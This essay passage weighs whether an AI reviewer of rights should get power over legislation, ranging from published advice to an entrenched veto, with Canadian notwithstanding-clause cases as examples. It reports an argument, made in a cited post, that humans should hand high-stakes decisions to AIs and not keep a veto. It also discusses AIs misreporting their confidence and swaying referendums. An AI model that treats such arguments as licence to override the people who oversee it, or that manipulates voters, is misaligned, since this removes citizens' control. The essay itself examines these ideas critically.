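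Imagining an AI that judges rights perfectly helps people find out what they object to, even though such an AI is unlikely to exist and nobody could recognise one. Someone who would let it override a legislature is worried about the errors of real AIs, so better evidence of accuracy should change her mind. More testing will not persuade a person who would refuse even a perfect AI, because she objects to something other than errors.

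### A power that nobody uses

The objections so far get stronger as the number of overrides rises. Others apply even if the power to override is never used. The British monarch last refused to approve a bill in 1708, but a republican who objects to the monarch having that power still objects after three centuries of disuse. Pettit's slave with a kind master has a similar complaint. On this view, the wrong is that citizens' decisions about rights take effect only if something else permits them.

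Such a loss is the same however often the AI uses its power. If all errors are equally bad, the accurate AI is worth having if the loss over the life of the 840 statutes is less than the harm from 12.3 overenforcements, and the perfect AI is worth having if it is less than the harm from 30.

If the objection is to the AI having the power at all, rare use makes that power harder to justify. If the legislature improved and passed only three bad statutes, even a perfect AI would prevent only three violations, and the arrangement would be as objectionable as before. If the objection is instead to each override, three overrides are as easy to justify as 30. So supporters who promise that the AI will seldom intervene answer only people who object to the overrides themselves.

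Brettschneider discusses the objection closest to this one. Critics asked whether his approach would justify a judiciary that chose its own successors, or an enlightened hereditary monarch, as long as the decisions were good. He grants that a dictator can bring about more or less democratic outcomes, but says such a regime would ignore the value of people making decisions for themselves. He adds that courts are different because legislators can debate a rejected law again and pass a new version.

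By answering this way, he concedes that an arrangement can be wrong in a way that no list of its decisions would reveal. His point about new versions also does little to support giving the AI this power. Parliament could redraft a statute that the AI had voided for a flaw in its wording, but if the AI rejected the statute's aim, it would presumably reject every draft.

### What the numbers leave open

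Nobody can measure *d*, and citizens would disagree about it as they disagree about rights, so somebody would have to settle its value. If citizens settle it by voting, they have already given their say priority over the AI's judgment. If the AI settles it, the AI is deciding the extent of its own power.

The calculation also assumes that violations and lost participation are separate. Hutchinson would deny this, because he thinks arguments about outcomes depend on arguments about process. People who hold the threshold or participation-first view would object that the two can't be traded off against each other, at least for part of the range.

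Adding everything together also hides who bears each loss. Two policies with equal totals can treat a small group of people very differently. An override takes the same small share of power from every voter, while a rights violation may fall entirely on a few thousand people.

Averages can mislead as well. Suppose six of the 30 violations are grave, each as bad as ten overenforcements, and the other 24 are minor, each half as bad as one overenforcement. The average violation is then as bad as 2.4 overenforcements, so a perfect AI passes the test easily if *d* is one. But overriding the 24 statutes with minor violations gains 12 in total and loses 24, so citizens would be better off if the AI left those statutes alone.

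### A marriage ban and a limit on holiday lights

Brettschneider gives a serious case and a marginal one. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the US Supreme Court struck down a state ban on interracial marriage. He argues that the ban interfered with perhaps the most important decision in a person's life and gave racial bigotry the force of law, so striking it down was a gain for democracy despite the loss from overriding elected representatives. His marginal case is a zoning rule that limits the brightness of holiday lights, which arguably restricts freedom of expression.

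Suppose that the AI correctly finds a violation in both cases. The four views then give these results:

| View | Ban on interracial marriage | Limit on holiday lights |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Override | Override, if the limit breaches a condition of democracy |
| Single scale | Override | Leave the law standing |
| Threshold | Override | Leave the law standing |
| Participation first | Leave the law standing | Leave the law standing |

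Virginia's ban on interracial marriage is a serious problem for the participation-first view. Defenders of that view could say that the state had long kept many black citizens from voting, so the ban never came from a fair procedure. But a legislature that everyone had elected fairly could pass the same law, and the couples would be no freer to marry.

The lights are awkward for the no-conflict view. A follower of Dworkin would probably say that such a slight restriction does not breach any condition of democracy. He would then need a threshold for how serious a restriction must be to breach one.

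The single-scale and threshold views agree about both laws but can disagree about others. A tax rule might unfairly take a few pounds from each of ten million people. On a single scale, these small wrongs may together outweigh what is lost by overriding the legislature, while on the threshold view nobody has suffered an injustice serious enough to justify an override. An AI applying a threshold would also need to judge accurately how serious a violation is, as well as whether there is one. People who disagree about whether the British ban on voting by prisoners violates a right tend to disagree about how serious the violation would be.

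The two cases favour views that give participation real weight but allow it to be overridden. Choosing between a single scale and a threshold is harder, though the choice matters less in extreme cases than in intermediate ones.

In the society Waldron describes, citizens care about rights and would recognise a ban on interracial marriage as an outrage. The grave violations that survived there would mostly be ones hardly anyone could see, so citizens would have little evidence besides the AI's judgment that the threshold had been crossed.

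### The case for handing over

The strongest recent argument for giving AIs power over moral decisions centres on unrecognised wrongs. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in the Forethought guest post *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to reflective AIs because nearly every past society committed serious moral errors, such as systematic oppression or judicial torture, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid them. Present or future errors might include neglecting wild animals' suffering and conscious digital minds, if such minds come to exist.

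The proposal requires strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They must also be good at philosophy, highly intelligent, stable in their preferences, and willing to revise their values for good reasons. They should first succeed at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise on important decisions for a period before making them. Bentham's Bulldog says that current AIs lack the necessary stability, and wants any early handover to be reversible by some legal process.

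The post also argues that advice would not be enough, because people already ignore moral conclusions they find inconvenient. Many who decide that eating meat is wrong keep eating it. People correct the errors they mind correcting least, so an AI would be left to point out the ones they most resist. The post compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the worry about disenfranchisement by arguing that the value of democratic participation may well depend on its results, and that even if it doesn't, the stakes could outweigh it. The post cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans, and argues that benefiting billions of beings would justify taking away one person's vote. On this argument, *w* is so large that no plausible *d* could change the result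 of the calculation.

That argument from scale gives little support to an AI that reviews ordinary legislation, because the fate of vast numbers of future minds does not depend on a rule about holiday lights or compensation for land. The point about resistance applies more directly, because some of the advice that legislators refused to follow would concern serious wrongs.

However, the chess comparison assumes what is in dispute. Both players accept checkmate as the end of the game, so even a beginner can confirm that Carlsen wins. Running a company also produces visible results, but neither test provides an agreed way to check a judgment about disputed rights. The post suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs reason better than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about rights too.

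Bentham's Bulldog also replies that if disenfranchising people is wrong, an AI with better moral judgment than ours would know it and leave them more control. By the same reasoning, if participation really does come first, an accurate reviewing AI would decline to override anything. This answers someone who fears that the AI will misuse its power, but not someone who objects to it having that power at all, because citizens would have their say only for as long as the AI judged that they should.

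### Deference that nobody withdraws

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, ask why an AI system that is good enough at summarising what a public thinks should not replace voting. Part of their answer, like Christiano's, is that a vote makes equality visible. They also doubt that a language model can answer for its decisions, because it can produce a plausible justification for almost anything. By contrast, people can hold a judge or an official to the principles she claims to believe in.

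Revel and Pénigaud's deeper objection is that citizens who regard an AI's judgment as superintelligent will stop placing conditions on its authority. Following the philosopher Cristina Lafont, they call this blind deference and say it abandons the ideal of free and equal citizens who govern themselves. They add that it would damage people's self-respect, which depends partly on seeing themselves as a source of valid claims. They want such systems to influence decisions without binding anyone.

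The legal safeguards that supporters usually offer don't answer this objection. A country might keep a procedure for removing the AI but never use it, because everyone assumed the AI knew better. Donahue's worry about collective moral achievement would apply there too.

It also undermines the calculation's assumption that *d* stays fixed as the AI improves. If accuracy makes people less willing to disagree, *d* rises as the AI gets better, and a more accurate AI could be harder to justify than a less accurate one. How fast *d* rises is an empirical question. People defer to surgeons and pilots without giving up their independence, but that deference is limited to one field, and they can usually see whether the patient recovers or the plane lands.

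Revel and Pénigaud fear that people will not resist an AI, while Bentham's Bulldog expects them to ignore it. If people deferred to the AI, the legislature would follow its advice anyway, so denying it the power to override would not by itself restore self-government. If people ignored its advice, the power would matter a great deal, but they would be obeying rulings they openly rejected, not deferring blindly.

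Both reactions could occur in the same country. Citizens might accept whatever the AI concluded about pension rules but defy it over abortion or the treatment of animals. The power to override would then have the most effect on questions where people held firm views, which are also where they would most resent losing their say.

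## Choosing how much power to grant

A country that wants an accurate AI to help protect rights does not have to give it the final word. It could choose among at least five powers, from least to most:

| Power | Effect when the AI finds a violation | What the legislature must do to keep the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Published advice | None in law | Nothing |
| Declaration of incompatibility | The statute stays in force but officially conflicts with the bill of rights | Nothing, though it may feel pressure to respond |
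| Compulsory delay | The statute cannot take effect for a fixed period | Wait |
| Reversible veto | The statute is void | Re-enact it by an ordinary majority |
| Entrenched veto | The statute is void | Amend the constitution |

Only the entrenched veto is strong review. Under the other four powers, the legislature keeps the last word.

It may seem that each step down the scale must lose some of the AI's accuracy, but this depends on how the legislature responds. In the invented example of 840 statutes, the accurate AI correctly identifies 28.5 violations and wrongly condemns 16.2 good statutes. Under an entrenched veto, all of these findings take effect. Under a weaker power, the legislature can accept some and reject others:

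| Legislature's response | Violations left standing | Good statutes lost | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every finding | 1.5 | 16.2 | 17.7 |
| Accepts 80% of correct findings and 40% of mistaken ones | 7.2 | 6.5 | 13.7 |
| Accepts half of each | 15.8 | 8.1 | 23.9 |
| Rejects every finding | 30 | 0 | 30 |

A legislature that is fairly good at recognising the AI's mistakes therefore leaves fewer errors than an entrenched veto would. But it also rejects 5.7 correct findings, so the entrenched veto still gives better outcomes if underenforcing a right is more than about 1.7 times as bad as overenforcing one.

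Nobody knows what the real percentages would be. Legislators who passed a bad statute out of prejudice would probably reject the AI's finding for the same reason, and a weak power would then fail where people most needed it.

### Advice and declarations

Published advice doesn't reduce anyone's voting power, so objections based on the right to participate don't apply to it. Revel and Pénigaud would allow an AI this kind of influence as long as it binds nobody. The main objection, made by Bentham's Bulldog, is that people ignore moral advice they find inconvenient. A legislature can also ignore advice without explaining why, although a rule could require it to publish a reply.

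A declaration of incompatibility is harder to ignore because it has official standing. British judges must first try to interpret a statute in a way that fits the rights in the European Convention. If they cannot, section 4 of the Human Rights Act 1998 lets a higher court declare the statute incompatible with those rights, but the statute stays in force. Ministers can then do nothing, propose new legislation, or amend the statute by a remedial order, which needs Parliament's approval.

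The UK Government's *Responding to human rights judgments*, published in December 2025, lists 63 declarations between October 2000 and July 2025. Higher courts overturned 13, four were still open to appeal, and five concerned provisions that Parliament had already changed. Of the remaining 41, remedial orders dealt with 11, other legislation with 16, and "various measures" with one, while 13 had no remedy yet. The declaration dealt with by "various measures" is the 2007 Scottish one on voting by prisoners, which the government counts as fully addressed although the ban is still law.

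Declarations usually lead to a change in the law, but the change can take years. In May 2021 a court in Northern Ireland objected to a rule that people seeking legal recognition of their gender must prove they have a "disorder". Four years later the government was still considering its response.

The same slowness limits the harm from a mistaken finding. In February 2024 the High Court issued a declaration against a statute that restricted sentence reviews for some people who had committed murder as children. The Court of Appeal disagreed and set the declaration aside in March 2025. The statute stayed in force throughout those 13 months, whereas a veto could have removed it.

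An AI's declarations may be less effective than those of British courts have been. Someone who wins a declaration from a British court but gets no remedy can take the case to the European Court of Human Rights and may win a binding judgment. Parliament would have less reason to heed an AI's declaration if no such court could then rule against Britain.

Waldron's argument allows for declarations because they are a form of weak review. Harel and Kahana's right to a hearing supports declarations if reconsideration by the legislature satisfies that right.

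### A compulsory delay

The British House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, after which the House of Commons can pass them without its consent. An AI with a similar power would give opponents of a bill time to organise and legislators time to study the AI's reasons. If the delay lasted long enough, voters could elect a different legislature. Latham's view that laws should come out of public argument supports a power to delay better than it supports a veto.

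A delay does take something from the majority. It favours the existing law while it lasts, and one of May's conditions was that a voting rule should favour neither option.

How much a one-year delay matters depends on the statute. Global News' *Canadian teachers’ groups condemn use of notwithstanding clause* describes a law that Alberta passed in October 2025 to end a three-week strike by 51,000 teachers, which had affected more than 740,000 children. Delaying that law for a year would have defeated its purpose. But if a statute would violate someone's rights for 20 years, a one-year delay prevents only a twentieth of the harm, unless the legislature changes its mind during the delay.

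### A veto that the legislature can reverse

Under a reversible veto, the AI's finding takes effect unless a majority of the legislature votes for the statute again in public, knowing that the AI found it to violate rights. More of the AI's findings would probably take effect than under a declaration, including more of its mistakes.

Canada has something close to this. Its courts can void statutes that violate the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982. But section 33, the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a statute will operate despite certain Charter rights. These include freedom of religion and expression, equality, and all of the Charter's legal rights, such as the right to a fair trial. Each declaration expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

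According to the Library of Parliament's *The Notwithstanding Clause of the Charter*, no entrenched constitutional document had contained such a clause before, though several Canadian statutes had. Some provincial premiers had refused to accept the Charter without the clause. One of them, the social democrat Allan Blakeney of Saskatchewan, feared that judges would block progressive laws, as American judges had in the *Lochner* era.

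If a majority can reverse the reviewer's rulings, it can still get its way when it disagrees, which answers most of the participation objection. Fallon sees no plausible objection to this kind of review. Fallon also points out that courts often have the advantage of ruling after a law's unforeseen effects have appeared, but that legislatures able to reverse those rulings would have the same information, so the advantage would largely disappear.

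A reversible veto also does better than an entrenched one on a concern from Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician*. Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that governs by its own judgment about justice, and thinks the usual arguments from good results and social equality may not rule it out. The missing objection might be that people could no longer see their social world as their own making. He is unsure how much weight this has, and suspects that many people would give up that sense of authorship for a large reduction in injustice. Under a reversible veto they would give up little of it, because their representatives could still pass a law despite the veto.

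### Too little reversal and too much

The power to reverse a veto matters little if legislators never dare to use it. In 1988 Quebec used the notwithstanding clause to restore limits on commercial signs in English, after the Supreme Court of Canada struck down similar limits. Protests and cabinet resignations followed, and legislatures then largely avoided the clause. They used it only once between 2002 and 2017, and the federal Parliament has never used it. Murray (2019), in *Philosophy and Constitutional Theory*, mentions a debate over whether Parliament's failure to use the clause shows that Canada's system has "collapsed" into judicial supremacy.

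The opposite failure is a legislature that routinely reverses the reviewer. Canadian legislatures have invoked the notwithstanding clause about 26 times since 1982, 12 of them in 2018 or later. The total depends on the counting method. Koshan's *The Notwithstanding Clause x 4 in Alberta* (2026) counts four uses by Alberta within a month in late 2025, though in only two statutes. In CTV News' *Quebec Appeal Court Bill 21 ruling fuels debate on notwithstanding clause*, law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron says governments avoided the clause for years because they feared political damage, and have used it more often since that taboo was broken.

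Several recent governments have also used the clause before any court ruled. Quebec did this in 2019 with Bill 21, which bans teachers, police officers and some other public officials from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec renewed the declaration in 2024. The civil-liberties group BCCLA, which opposes the law, reports that Quebec invoked the clause again in 2025 and in spring 2026 to extend the restrictions.

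Alberta used the clause to end a court case already under way. A judge had blocked the province's restrictions on medical treatment for transgender minors pending a full decision. Western Standard's *Judge dismisses legal challenge to UCP's use of the notwithstanding clause* reports that the government invoked the clause in December 2025, which cancelled the injunction. Premier Danielle Smith said that elected officials are responsible for making laws and that "gatekeepers" should not block them.

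This is a process-based reason that Waldron might accept. But a legislature that acts before the reviewer rules cannot learn from the ruling. In the invented example, this amounts to rejecting every finding without reading it, so all 30 violations stand.

The text of section 33 was the same in both periods, so the wording of a power does not determine how legislators will use it. These two failures correspond to the opposing fears that people will defer to AI blindly and that they will ignore it.

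Observers could not easily tell from the number of reversals alone whether the system was working. A legislature that never reversed the accurate AI in the example would accept all of its mistakes, while one that could identify those mistakes perfectly would reverse about 36% of its findings. But a legislature could also reverse 36% at random. Observers would have to look at whether legislators answer the AI's arguments and sometimes change their minds because of them.

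### The Canadian ruling of November 2026

On 27 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld most of Quebec's Bill 21. According to the law firm Torys' summary, *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), all seven judges agreed that Quebec had validly invoked the notwithstanding clause. Three judges held that a legislature only has to meet formal requirements. Three others thought there were also substantive limits, such as a bar on using the clause to extinguish a right permanently. The seventh, Justice Martin, did not decide whether such limits exist.

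The judges also held, by four to three, that courts may still declare that a statute violates Charter rights even when the clause protects the statute. The majority held that the clause suspends the legal consequences of a violation but does not stop a court from identifying it. The dissenting judges thought such declarations would draw courts into abstract or advisory rulings.

The judges nevertheless issued no declaration about Bill 21, even though four of them thought it violated Charter rights. Three of the four would have issued one, but the fourth, Martin, thought a declaration was unnecessary because she would have struck down the main provisions under section 28, which guarantees Charter rights equally to men and women. Four judges rejected that use of section 28, so her preferred remedy failed too. A single reviewing AI would at least avoid this kind of deadlock.

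After this ruling, Canada has a combination of powers that might suit an AI. A legislature can keep its statute for only five years before having to renew it, and in the meantime a court can tell voters that the statute violates rights. *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec's secularism law* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Joe Ortona, who chairs the school board that led the challenge, said the board's seven-year legal challenge had cost more than $1 million and that it would keep campaigning, with the next renewal due in 2029. An AI could presumably rule much sooner and more cheaply.

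Expiry does not guarantee that legislatures will use the clause with restraint. After a public backlash in 2022, Ontario repealed a law that the clause protected, but Quebec has already renewed Bill 21 once. Alberta had intervened in the case to defend the clause, and in the Government of Alberta's *Supreme Court upholds notwithstanding clause* (2026), its justice minister welcomed the ruling and said his government would "never hesitate to use every legal tool available".

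A country that copied the Canadian clause for an AI could bar its legislature from invoking the clause before the AI had ruled. The legislature would first have to debate the AI's ruling and reasons. It could then re-enact the statute for a limited period, with an election before any renewal. Waldron could still object that the AI's prestige favoured one side, but every citizen's representative would have an equal vote on the result.

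### A veto that needs a constitutional amendment

In practice, an entrenched veto differs from a reversible one only for statutes that the legislature would re-enact after hearing the AI's reasons. In the example, a legislature that accepted 80% of the AI's correct findings and 40% of its mistaken ones would re-enact about 15.4 statutes, of which 5.7 violate rights and 9.7 do not. Entrenching the veto would prevent the 5.7 violations but also block the other 9.7 statutes, and in every case it would override a majority that had considered the matter twice.

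With *w* as the weight of one underenforcement and *d* as the loss of the citizens' say, as before, entrenching the veto is worthwhile only if

5.7 × *w* > 9.7 + 15.4 × *d*

*w* must be above about 1.7 if *d* is zero, about 3.1 if *d* is 0.5, and about 4.4 if *d* is one. The condition would be easier to meet if legislators were worse at recognising the AI's mistakes, or if the violations they insisted on were especially serious.

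People who hold the single-scale view could support an entrenched veto if they thought *w* was high and *d* was low. Dworkin's argument supports such a veto over statutes that breach the conditions of democracy, and Ely's supports one to correct faults in the electoral process. But most of the participation claims still count against it, including the losing citizen's complaint that a majority cannot reverse the decision. Also, when a conscientious legislature insists on its statute, it is likely that nobody can check the AI's accuracy.

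Some constitutions are harder to amend than others. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. In Ireland, parliament proposes an amendment and a simple majority of voters can approve it at a referendum. An AI's veto would be much less objectionable in Ireland, because supporters and opponents of a ruling would have equal votes on whether to reverse it.

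### Which questions, and how much deference

A country need not grant the same power over every subject. The Canadian Charter, for example, does not let legislatures use the notwithstanding clause to override the right to vote or to sit in a legislature. All seven judges therefore struck down a part of Bill 21 that required members of Quebec's National Assembly to sit with their faces uncovered. Ely would approve of this limit, because without it a majority could use the clause to exclude its opponents.

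Fallon's argument suggests further distinctions. He wants courts to hold back where fundamental rights conflict, or where a legislature protects one such right without plausibly threatening another. On this approach, an AI could veto a law that jails people for criticising the government, issue a declaration about a law on hate speech, and at most advise on ordinary economic regulation.

Alberta's strike law shows how hard it can be to classify a dispute. The teachers' groups say the law violated a constitutional right to strike, while the government says it prevented irreparable harm to pupils' learning. If pupils have a fundamental right to education that a three-week strike threatens, the dispute is a conflict of rights and the AI should have a smaller role. Otherwise, the AI could use its full power. Whoever classifies the dispute therefore largely decides how much power the AI has. The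 Canadian judges split four to three on a similar question, whether section 28 was beyond the reach of the notwithstanding clause.

The AI also needs a rule about how sure it must be before it acts. Let *p* be the probability that a statute violates rights. The expected harm of upholding the statute is *p* × *w*. The expected harm of striking it down is 1 − *p*, for the chance of losing a good law, plus *d* for the loss of the citizens' say. The AI should therefore strike it down only if

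*p* > (1 + *d*) / (1 + *w*)

Suppose *d* is 0.5. If *w* is four, the AI should act when it thinks the probability of a violation is above 30%. If rights conflict, *w* is about one, and the required probability rises to 75%. If *d* is also one, even certainty is not enough. This supports Fallon's advice to do less when there are rights on both sides, and the argument does not depend on courts and legislatures being equally accurate.

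A legislature could write such a threshold into law. It cannot easily do this for judges, who rarely state their confidence as a number. The legislature, rather than the AI, would then decide how much deference the AI should show. But the threshold would restrain the AI only if its probabilities were reliable. Researchers can test this on factual predictions by checking whether events the AI rates 75% likely happen about 75% of the time. No such test exists for disputed rights, and makers who wanted the AI to intervene could have it report a higher probability.

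### Asking the voters first

Supporters of a stronger power might answer the participation objection by putting that power to a referendum. Suppose voters could grant the AI an entrenched veto for five years, after which it would lapse unless a majority renewed it. A citizen who lost under one of the AI's rulings could no longer object that she hadn't been consulted, because she had an equal vote on the veto and would soon have another. People who came of age just after one referendum would wait at most five years for the next.

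This is a better answer than most courts can give, but it does not fully meet the objection. Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* that a people could vote to set up a dictatorship without making the dictatorship democratic. Citizens who elect a legislature also hand decisions to someone else, but they choose among candidates with competing views, whereas the referendum offers them one reviewer for every question. Someone who likes the AI's rulings on police searches and dislikes its rulings on abortion must accept or reject both. Separate votes on separate subjects would reduce this problem, but Estlund's objection would remain, since a majority's approval does not make a power acceptable to every qualified point of view.

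The rule for ending the veto matters as much as the rule for granting it. If ending it took a two-thirds vote, its supporters would have the same unfair advantage that Waldron finds in constitutional amendments. If a majority could withdraw it at any time, it would hardly be entrenched. A middle option is for the veto to expire after a fixed term unless the AI's supporters win a vote to renew it.

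Withdrawing the AI's power could also become less realistic over time. If legislators in the example came to rely on the AI and stopped checking their bills for violations, switching it off would leave 100 standing instead of 30, until they learned to check again. Voters at the second referendum would have a worse alternative to the AI than voters at the first, and might renew its power mainly because they had come to depend on it.

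A referendum also gives the AI less authority if AI systems can sway the vote. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Neither result shows that AI could change as many minds about a constitutional question, on which voters would hear from many sources. But if voters would otherwise reject the veto by 52% to 48%, persuading just over 2% of them to switch sides would reverse the result.

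People can be persuaded by an AI without losing their independence, because good arguments persuade people too. But an AI's success in persuading them does not show that its arguments were good. Suttle and Lillis found that stronger AI advocates won more often even though every advocate argued each side equally often. A campaign run by the most persuasive system could likewise succeed whatever the merits of the proposal.

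A country could ban the reviewing AI and its makers from campaigning and require other AI systems to identify themselves. It could also hold two votes a year apart, as New Zealand did on its electoral system, so that there is time to expose misleading claims. AI persuasion would affect parliamentary elections, so it weakens the legislature's claim to speak for citizens too. But elections recur, while an entrenched veto could outlast the campaign that created it. Having the veto expire automatically would help, unless AI systems can sway each renewal as easily as the first vote.

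### What governments and voters have tried

No country appears to have given an AI binding power over statutes. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to help draft laws and suggest amendments. People still decide which laws to adopt, so the AI's power is closest to published advice. This example is weak evidence of what voters lose when an AI gains power over laws, because the country's Federal National Council is mainly advisory and voters choose only half its members.

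In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, to reduce corruption in government contracts. The decree appointing his government made Rama responsible for Diella. Awarding contracts is also quite different from reviewing laws that an elected parliament has passed.

AI candidates have had little success. Lechterman mentions the chatbot Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, and SAM, a similar project in New Zealand. Both were simple programs that answered voters' questions about their positions, and neither has won an election. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving each citizen a personal bot that would learn their opinions and negotiate laws with other citizens' bots. This would preserve more equality among citizens than a single AI that reviews laws, but the bots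 would reproduce their owners' moral mistakes.

Some of the public supports going further. Lechterman reports a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China but only 40% in the United States and 31% in the United Kingdom. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed a good deal. Respondents could also favour replacing politicians with AI and still want to be able to vote the AI out.
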